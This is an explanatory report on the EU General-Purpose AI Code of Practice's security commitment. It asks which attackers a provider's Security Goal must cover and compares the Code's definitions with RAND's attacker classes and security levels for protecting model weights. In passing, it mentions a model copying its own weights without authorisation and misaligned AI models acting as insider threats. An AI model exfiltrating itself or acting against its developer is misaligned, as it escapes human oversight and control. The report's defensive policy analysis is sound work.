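# Which attackers the security goal in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must cover

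## What the Code's security commitment asks and whom it binds

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is a voluntary set of commitments that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to companies that provide the most capable models. A company that signs up to this chapter must state in writing which attackers it intends its security to stop, which the Code calls the Security Goal. Much of the company's security planning depends on this goal, because protection that would stop a criminal gang may do very little against a foreign intelligence service.

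These companies most need to protect the file that contains their model. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters in the Code and weights by most security writers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model can write, translate, program or do chemistry. Anyone who copies them and has the computers to run them can use the model with all its abilities.

When a model is stolen, the provider's safeguards stop working, either immediately or soon after. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, published on 10 July 2025, gives examples of such safeguards: filtering a model's inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Filters and access limits work only while the provider runs the model, and someone who holds the parameters can often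 train the refusals away. The Code also expects a provider to withdraw or recall a model from the market if its risks turn out to be unacceptable, but nobody can recall a stolen copy.

The harm a thief could do with a stolen model depends on the model's capabilities. The Code requires every provider within its scope to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists a model's vulnerability to leakage or theft among the possible sources of such risks. It also treats the unauthorised copying of weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach. The provider must report such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

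### From the AI Act to Commitment 6

The legal duty behind the Code's security commitment is in Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. It obliges providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models and whose effects can spread at scale. It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can designate further models on other grounds, such as the number of users or access to tools. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left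 Article 55 unchanged, as Holistic AI's *Article 55* notes.

Article 55 does not define "adequate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, count the article among the Act's cybersecurity provisions with legal shortcomings. Recital 115 comes closest to explaining the term. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of an EU law without creating duties of their own. According to the text in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. The recital suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, through measures that include technical and physical access controls. It does not specify who might cause these problems or how strong an attacker a provider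 must prepare for.

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, Signatories (providers that have signed the Code and rely on it) commit to an adequate level of protection for their models and the models' physical infrastructure. This covers the whole model lifecycle, including the months before release, when the parameters already exist but outsiders cannot yet use the model. To be adequate, the protection must keep the systemic risks arising from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable".

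Commitment 4 covers how a Signatory decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, the Signatory normally defines tiers of model capability, explains how it will use them to make that decision, and applies them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that someone gets around the security measures. If the risk is not acceptable, the Signatory must add protection or restrict the model, then reassess the risk before going ahead. So the security a provider needs depends on the damage that its model could do if stolen. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the provider cannot show that its security is adequate merely by showing that it matches that of competitors.

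The Code covers two of the recital's dangers elsewhere. Circumvention of safety measures, such as tricking a model into answering a forbidden question, falls mainly under Commitment 5 on safety mitigations. The Code's definition of insider threats includes accidental leaks.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. For any other model, the duty lasts until its parameters are publicly available for download or the provider has securely deleted them.

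### The wording of Measure 6.1

Measure 6.1 requires Signatories to set a security goal that names the "threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". The Measure describes these actors as "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, Signatories must take into account "at least the current and expected capabilities of their models".

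The Measure thus requires a goal that somebody can later check against the facts. Measure 6.2 obliges the Signatory to meet that goal with appropriate mitigations, including those in the Code's Appendix 4. A Signatory may replace the specific mitigations listed there with others that achieve the same objective. The appendix applies whatever the goal contains, so a Signatory cannot avoid it by setting a modest Security Goal. An ambitious goal may well require more than the appendix does.

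The goal must also specify threat actors, meaning the people, organisations or AI systems that might attack. A promise of "industry-leading security" doesn't specify any, so on a plain reading it would not satisfy the Measure, however good the security was. The wording is less definite about whether each model needs its own goal. It refers to one goal and to "models", while the Model Report, the document a Signatory gives the regulator about a model, must describe the goal. A Signatory could presumably keep one goal for all its models or raise it for the strongest ones, provided that the goal fits what each model can do.

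Measure 6.1 lists three classes of attacker: non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". Non-state external threats are outsiders without government backing, and the Code defines their strength in numbers of people, months and euros. Insider threats come from people or AI systems that already have access to sensitive resources. The Code's Glossary defines the first two terms but not the third. Measure 6.1 also doesn't specify whether the expectations that count are those of the company, the regulator or any reasonable, informed person.

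The last part of the sentence links the goal to capabilities, because a more capable model is more worth stealing and likely to attract stronger attackers. "Expected" capabilities count as well, so a goal that suits today's model can already be too low if the company is training a much stronger one. Signatories should already have the information to judge this, since the Code also requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. However, Measure 6.2 lets them introduce the required protection in stages as capabilities grow.

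The scope of the security goal depends heavily on the word "including", which in ordinary English can introduce either a required list or mere examples. In the Glossary, Samwald and colleagues define it as introducing "a non-exhaustive set that is to be understood as the minimum required", and add that the listed items indicate what further items might look like. They used other wording for mere illustrations. Measure 5.1 calls its safety mitigations "examples", and the definition of insider threats lists senior managers and disgruntled employees after "e.g.".

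A Security Goal must therefore cover all three classes, and one that covers only outsiders and insiders is incomplete. A Signatory might conclude that it expects no other attackers, but it must have considered the question and have reasons for its conclusion. Because the set is open, covering the three classes does not guarantee that the list is sufficient.

In practice, leaving the list open may add little. It is hard to think of an attacker whom a company could name in advance but who is not a defined outsider, an insider, or someone the company expects. Most disputes over the reach of a Security Goal will probably concern which attackers count as "expected".

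The Code's recitals give some help with such disputes, but they can support opposite answers. Under one, every Measure is to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours counting a doubtful attacker in. Another makes proportionality a principle, so that mitigation should match the size of the risk. A company could cite it against preparing for an unlikely threat to a model of limited power. A further clause subjects the chapter to any guidance on the AI Act from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

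### Voluntary, but with a regulator behind it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). No company has to sign it. Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means".

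Signing the Code gives companies a way to demonstrate compliance that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed is adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also promises Signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement for Signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, so the Security Goal is one of the things it will check.

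However, the Code's first stated objective includes the reservation that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A harmonised standard would go further by giving a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty. In principle, a Signatory could fully follow Measure 6.1 and the Commission could still find its cybersecurity inadequate under Article 55.

The Commission's assessment of the Code can also change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The new wording, which Holistic AI's *Article 56* shows in context, requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the duties in Article 55, keep monitoring whether they achieve their objectives, and publish its assessment of their adequacy.

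Kroet (2025) reported some 26 companies among the first to sign the Code, on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which is enough to bring it under Commitment 6. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The Commission warns that new signatures may take a while to appear.

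Most providers on that list probably never have to write a Security Goal. A provider whose models carry no systemic risk may adhere only to the general duties on documentation and copyright. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They also warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could capture hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

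Companies that did not sign the Code are still subject to Article 55, wherever they are based, if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. They do not have to write a document titled "Security Goal", but it is hard to see how they could defend their level of protection as adequate without saying which attackers it protects against, and the Code is the obvious standard for judging their answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations outside Europe.

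The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a day later. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products, but did not change this date. The Office can now request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

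It is less certain how hard the Office will push providers to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still favors technical dialogue with providers first, with formal powers used if that is not enough. Staffing may also limit enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

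Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This extension covers all three models the drafters gave as examples, but not the models that have since replaced them.

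## RAND's five classes of attacker and five security levels

The Code gives numbers for only one kind of attacker, the outsider without government backing. Measuring how much stronger an intelligence service is, and how much more protection it would take to stop one, requires another scale. The usual one comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop attacks of the class with the same number. The Code's definition of non-state external threats closely resembles one part of OC3.

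### How RAND built the scale

The scale is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. Six came from national security agencies, six from the information security industry and two from research on insider threats. The other four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies. Nevo and colleagues also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

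They compiled 38 attack vectors from this material, in nine categories. An attack vector is a distinct way for a thief to get closer to a model's weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, tampering with suppliers' products and armed break-ins. They included most vectors because somebody had used them in a real attack. They included a few others because several experts said that secret cases existed, or because most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely.

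The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. Nevo and colleagues showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores. The final scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not true averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The scores are good enough to rank attackers, but not to calculate precise odds.

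RAND used the scores to help assign security measures to levels. A measure against a given attack vector goes into the lowest level at which the matching class of attacker scores above 1 on a five-point scale. RAND then adjusted the assignments through further rounds of consultation, partly to add backup layers in case one defence fails.

### The five classes of attack

RAND describes each class as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a reference case, so the figures below are the upper end of each class.

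| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Prior access | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
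| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None | World-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies |
| OC3: insider threats | Far less expertise than the syndicates | Not specified | Far fewer resources than the syndicates | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees; a senior member of the research team |
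| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Not specified | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state resources | Access developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

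The classes describe operations, and one organisation can run operations in several of them. A capable criminal group that scans the internet for easy victims is running an OC2 operation, even if it could manage OC3 against a target it cared about. The top cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 for a few targets. A Security Goal that mentions only "state actors" therefore does not specify whether the company is preparing for a $10 million operation or a $1 billion one.

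The step from OC3 to OC4 is larger than the budgets suggest. An OC4 attacker has ten times the budget, but it can also recruit spies, break into buildings and tap communications, and a government shields it from prosecution. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so RAND warns that a single operation costs them much less than the full price of developing the attack.

RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because it judged that robust protection against either takes a similar investment. The protective measures for the two only partly overlap, so a company could spend heavily on keeping hackers out and still be exposed to its own staff.

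### From criminals to states in the feasibility table

Each feasibility score gives the estimated chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and the theft itself may take several such operations.

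In the attack vector that RAND calls candidate placement, the attacker gets its own agent hired by the company. Nevo and colleagues score it 1 for a crime syndicate (OC3), which means at most a 20% chance of success, 3 for a routine state operation (OC4), which means about an even chance, and 5 for a top-priority state operation (OC5), which means more than 80%. Under RAND's rule, measures aimed specifically at planted employees first become necessary at SL4.

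The score for access to a large supply of zero-days (software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about) rises similarly, from 2 for OC3 to 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Because OC3 already scores above 1, defences against zero-days have to start at SL3. Social engineering, or tricking staff into giving away access, scores 5 for all three classes, so a state has little advantage over a competent gang in this area.

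Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. (RAND gives the number as eight in its text and about a dozen in its summary.) They include candidate placement, armed break-ins, breaching the physical protection of hardware, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals a machine gives off. A company that plans only for OC3 could reasonably leave out all nine.

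The scores describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked the AI-specific vectors, social engineering and password cracking as likely to change fast, but it did not mark the search for individual zero-days, which it scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals. Thiergart (2025) reported in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. AI models have improved a lot since then, so the scores for the weaker classes are probably too low now. An attacker's headcount also matters less when one person can direct many AI agents.

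### What the security levels promise

Each level is defined by outcomes and has a benchmark that lists the minimum measures experts thought necessary to reach it. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | What the system should achieve | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security products |
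| SL2 | Likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely stops cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | An insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
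| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret US intelligence, eight independent layers |

These definitions depend on the word "likely", but RAND attaches no percentage to it. The rule for assigning measures gives some idea of how much risk remains. An attack vector that scores 1 at a given level needs no dedicated defence there, and a score of 1 can mean a success rate of nearly one in five for that step. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 cover only "most" operations by the relevant class of attacker. The SL5 definition also omits "likely" and requires only a plausible claim that the system provides this protection.

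RAND's estimates are also for single operations, but determined attackers try more than once. If, for illustration, a system stops 90% of OC4 operations, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds is about 65%. A company could therefore meet the definition of SL4 and still lose its weights to a state within a few years.

Following a benchmark doesn't prove that a company has reached the security level either. RAND points out that many attack vectors are independent routes to the weights, so extra spending on software security doesn't make up for a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. A company may also reach the level with measures other than those in the benchmark.

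### What the scale leaves out

RAND presents its classes as thresholds along a continuum. An operation with 30 people and $3 million falls between the thresholds for OC3 and OC4. RAND advises readers to pick the class that fits best and adjust their defences from there. It calls the benchmarks preliminary and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these views, so they deserve less confidence than those for the lower levels.

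The report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It leaves out the protection of training data, source code and model architecture, as well as sabotage and the misuse of a model through its normal interface. It mostly assumes that the state attacker is foreign and wants to stay hidden. RAND thinks companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

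RAND also doesn't say which level any particular model needs. Under the Code, that depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) filled one of the gaps by applying the same method to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. RAND consulted 20 experts, identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). To avoid confusion, it renamed the older levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. It kept the five attacker classes from 2024 and did not adjust them for what AI now adds to an attacker's abilities.

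Know-how is harder to protect than weights, because a valuable idea may fit into a short conversation, whereas weights are large files that a company can keep in a few places. Six of the 44 vectors are new for this reason, including coaxing information out of employees, recruiting former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the victim's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL5 this could involve a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

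A company can choose different levels for the two assets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. The weight levels match a Security Goal more closely, because Commitment 6 concerns models and their physical infrastructure. But Recital 115 of the AI Act lists algorithms among the things to secure, so a provider can't dismiss the insight levels altogether.

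### How close anyone is to SL4 and SL5

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". They saw no feasible way to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. They thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and advised companies to start soon. Putting all of them in place would probably require help from national security agencies.

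SL4 looked more attainable, although it too would make companies' work much less convenient and productive. At this level RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware for the most critical protections, so companies may have to change how they set up data centres. SL4 depends heavily on confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. RAND expected this to be feasible in the near term but did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

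A year later, most frontier developers were still somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, according to a personal estimate by Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force. She thought a few might have begun on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. Her estimate is an informed guess, because no company had published such an assessment.

Nevo, RAND's lead author, repeated the warning about SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also from 2025. He wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states. He proposed a US government programme that would start with small pilot sites for running models and then build full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars.

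The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's outline into detailed requirements. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and concentrates on what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The contributors, including OpenAI's security chiefs, did not necessarily endorse all of it.

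The draft requires a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in even more isolated enclaves within that network, each in a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from sending the weights out over the network, even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers between enclaves would require encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

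Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they have not solved. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data. Commercial AI chips are also still not secure enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and chip makers' security models exclude physical attacks. RAND had recommended special hardware that holds the weights and lets users only run the model. In July 2026, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* still listed such hardware as a proposal.

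"SL5" also means more now than it did in 2024. The Task Force's draft covers research secrets and a model's inputs and outputs as well as its weights, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It also treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat, though it has no measures specific to them yet. So a company that promises SL5 should say whose version it means.

RAND has since become more optimistic about running trained models at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, sets out a design for SL5 facilities for this purpose that companies or governments could build today with proven technologies. RAND recommends the design for national security and emergency response. The paper does not show that a company could train its models at SL5 or protect an ordinary commercial service to that standard, but it does mean that the 2024 report is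 no longer proof that SL5 is impossible for every purpose.

Official standards are less advanced. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published a first draft on the security of AI data centres on 27 July. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic security recommendations. Such standards may yet include RAND's levels, as a workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre titled "RAND SL3 Standard" and one by Thiergart on SL5.

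## Outside attackers without state backing

Every Security Goal must cover "non-state external threats". The Code's Glossary defines these as hostile operations by non-state actors who are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the specific operation, and start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target organisation.

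A provider whose goal covers only lone hackers, or only attackers with EUR 100,000, therefore does not meet Measure 6.1. It is harder to work out what the ten-person team could do, and so how much protection the provider needs.

### The definition beside RAND's OC3

Most of the definition comes almost word for word from OC3, the middle of RAND's five classes of attack. The Code of Practice also mentions RAND's report in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance against which providers can compare their security. A few of the Code's changes to RAND's definition affect who is covered.

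| Element | The Code's definition | OC3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Non-state actors "roughly comparable to" the benchmark | Operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the benchmark | States excluded; "less capable than" dropped |
| People | Ten experienced cybersecurity professionals | Ten experienced information security professionals | Kept in substance |
| Time | Several months | Several months | Kept |
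| Budget for the operation | Up to EUR 1 million | Up to $1 million | New currency, so a slightly higher limit |
| Infrastructure | Major, already in place | Major, already in place | Kept |
| Access at the start | None | None | Kept |
| Insiders | Defined separately | Part of the same class | Moved |
| Example attackers | None | Criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dropped here; employees and infiltrated spies reappear under insiders |

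In RAND's sentence, "roughly" applies to the whole description, so an operation with twelve people and $1.2 million still fits if its overall strength is about right. Samwald and colleagues split the sentence into three numbered conditions and kept "roughly" only in the one about people. Read literally, their definition excludes a team that spends EUR 1.1 million or finishes the job in a week.

They probably did not mean the conditions to work that way. The conditions make more sense as a description of how strong an attack a provider's defences must withstand, because defences that hold against ten people for several months should also hold against the same people for a week. The Code's recitals support this reading. Because AI is developing rapidly, they call for purposive interpretation so that the chapter remains "effective, relevant, and future-proof".

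The Code doesn't say how long "several months" is. RAND's next weaker class of attacker has several weeks and its next stronger one has a year, so three to nine months seems reasonable. A cautious provider would plan for the longer end of that range, since more time lets attackers try more often to trick an employee or wait for a new software flaw. RAND warns that at this level an attacker may have spent more time researching a system than its developers did.

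The attackers' infrastructure could include servers, malware and networks of hijacked computers. They have it before the operation begins, so its cost does not count toward their EUR 1 million budget. Neither the Code nor RAND's definition specifies whether infrastructure includes a private stock of zero-day flaws. If it does, the attackers could start with several of them, and the budget limit would restrict them much less than it seems to.

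The condition about access applies only to the start of the operation. Attackers who buy a stolen password from another criminal, or pay an employee to let them in, fit the definition because they began without access. A former contractor whose login still opens sensitive systems counts as an insider. The condition also concerns only access to the target organisation. A gang that already controls one of the provider's software suppliers is still an outsider on a literal reading, although it may be able to reach the provider's own network directly from that supplier.

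Despite the words "in cybersecurity", these attackers may also use methods other than hacking. Nevo and colleagues gave OC3 a feasibility score of 4 out of 5 for bribery and for extortion, the same score as for finding an individual zero-day and for planting a malicious portable device. They gave lone professionals (OC2) only 1 for bribery and for extortion.

Some of the OC3 scores may be too high for the outside attackers the Code covers, because each score represents the most capable actor in the class, and OC3 also includes insiders and terrorists. For example, the score of 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems may reflect those actors more than hackers. Still, RAND's experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two stronger classes, so these scores are a reasonable place to start.

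### What EUR 1 million buys

Suppose the ten attackers work full time for six months. The budget then comes to about EUR 16,700 per person-month, which may have to cover their pay and everything they buy.

It might, for example, buy an exploit, a working method of using a software flaw to break in. RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop one that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. The table treats this as EUR 500,000 and shows what remains at three assumed levels of pay and with pay left out.

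| Monthly pay per person | Total pay for six months | Left for exploits and bribes | Left after one EUR 500,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 5,000 | EUR 300,000 | EUR 700,000 | EUR 200,000 |
| EUR 8,000 | EUR 480,000 | EUR 520,000 | EUR 20,000 |
| EUR 12,000 | EUR 720,000 | EUR 280,000 | Cannot afford it |
| Not counted | – | EUR 1,000,000 | EUR 500,000 |

If pay counts toward the budget, a six-month team can afford the exploit only if each person earns no more than about EUR 8,300 a month. The length of the operation matters just as much. At EUR 12,000 a month per person, a six-month team can't afford the exploit, but a three-month team spends only EUR 360,000 on pay and would have EUR 140,000 left after buying it.

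The phrase "total budget" suggests that pay counts. However, members of a criminal gang may work for a share of the proceeds, which costs nothing in advance, and a firm of industrial spies would be paying its staff anyway. RAND's figures for OC4, the class above, also suggest that pay is excluded. They come to about $8,300 per person-month, which would leave little for the spying and physical operations RAND expects from this class if it also had to cover salaries. This is weak evidence, because all of RAND's budgets are round numbers and may never have been checked against a payroll.

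If pay is not counted, the attackers can buy two such exploits, or one exploit and EUR 500,000 worth of bribes. The second exploit could be decisive because RAND's benchmark for SL3, the level meant to stop OC3, calls for two independent layers of security. If breaching each layer takes one exploit at this price, a team with the full million gets through both layers, while a team that has to pay itself EUR 8,000 a month gets through only one. Real attacks are more complicated, since a convincing email can achieve the same result as an expensive exploit, and a flaw in Chrome is no help against a server that doesn't run it.

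A Security Goal is safer if it assumes that attackers have the whole EUR 1 million on top of their pay. It is also simpler, because the provider doesn't have to guess what criminals earn.

### Attackers at the edge of the definition

A lone hacker is clearly not comparable to ten professionals, and the Code omits RAND's words "less capable than". This omission makes very little difference, because each of RAND's attacker classes has all the capacities of the classes below it, and none of the 38 attack vectors gets a lower score as the attacker gets stronger. Defences that stop the ten-person team should therefore stop most weaker attackers. Weak attackers are much more numerous, though, and the general measures in the Code's Appendix 4, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates, are useful against their mass attacks.

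A criminal group that spends EUR 10 million on stealing a model exceeds the budget limit in the Glossary's definition. The group is plainly an outside attacker without state backing, but a Glossary term has only the meaning the Glossary gives it, so the Security Goal can cover the group only as one of the "other expected threat actors". The limit applies to spending on the specific operation, not to the group's wealth, so a gang with EUR 50 million in the bank that spends EUR 800,000 on the theft is still within it.

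Some groups would have good reason to spend more than EUR 1 million. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who could sell a model for a tenth of GPT-4's training cost would profit even after spending several times the Code's limit. Finding a buyer may be difficult, and a gang might prefer targets that are easier to turn into cash. But a provider that leaves richer criminals out of its goal should be able to explain why it doesn't expect them to attack.

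A commercial rival that hires hackers to steal a model is also a non-state actor, and the definition covers it up to the same limits on people and money. A large technology company could easily afford to exceed those limits, but it too would then be covered only as an expected actor. RAND's scores also take into account whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks, and an established company has a lot to lose if somebody traces the theft back to it.

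The rival could also get its own agent hired by the provider, which counts as an insider threat under the Code. Or it could train its own model on the answers of the provider's model without breaking in, a technique known as distillation. RAND includes distillation among its attack vectors and gives OC3 a score of 2 for it. It is unclear whether buying answers in bulk through an ordinary customer account counts as unauthorised access or model theft under Commitment 6.

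Freelancers secretly hired by a government are the hardest attackers to classify as state or non-state, because they are private individuals carrying out a state's operation. If they have ten people and EUR 1 million, the label makes no practical difference, because they are equally hard to stop whoever pays them. The provider will also rarely know who is paying. The label matters once the government provides support that the definition leaves out, such as more money, intercepted communications or protection from arrest. The provider then has to consider them as other expected threat actors, along with state-sponsored attackers in general.

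### Ten professionals in the age of AI agents

Three people with many AI agents may now be able to do what used to take ten. They fit the definition if "roughly comparable to" refers to capability, but are too few if it refers to headcount. The capability reading is much more convincing, because the Code compares the attackers to ten professionals without requiring that there be ten of them, and RAND's original wording explicitly ranks operations by how capable they are.

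On this reading, AI also leaves more of the budget for things other than pay. Three people earning EUR 8,000 a month for six months cost EUR 144,000, which leaves EUR 856,000 for AI services, exploits and bribes. The ten-person team in the earlier example had EUR 520,000 left at the same rate of pay.

It is less clear how to classify a team of ten professionals who also use AI agents and get as much done as thirty could in 2024, when RAND published its scale. If the benchmark is a professional with 2024 tools, this team exceeds the definition, and a provider would have to include it only as an expected actor. If the benchmark is a professional with today's tools, the team fits the Code's description, and the minimum rises automatically as the tools improve.

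The Code gives no date for its benchmark. The second reading fits better with the recital about keeping the chapter future-proof, and it would be odd to base the standard on an experienced professional who doesn't use the field's normal tools. RAND's classes, unchanged since 2024, don't settle which reading is right.

How much difference the choice makes depends on what AI does for attackers. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, said it had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, as reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks", software intended for authorised security testing, against organisations in several sectors. The frameworks made attacks faster, larger and more persistent. They also made attacks cheaper, largely because attackers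 could combine the frameworks with capable open models or with access from illegal resellers.

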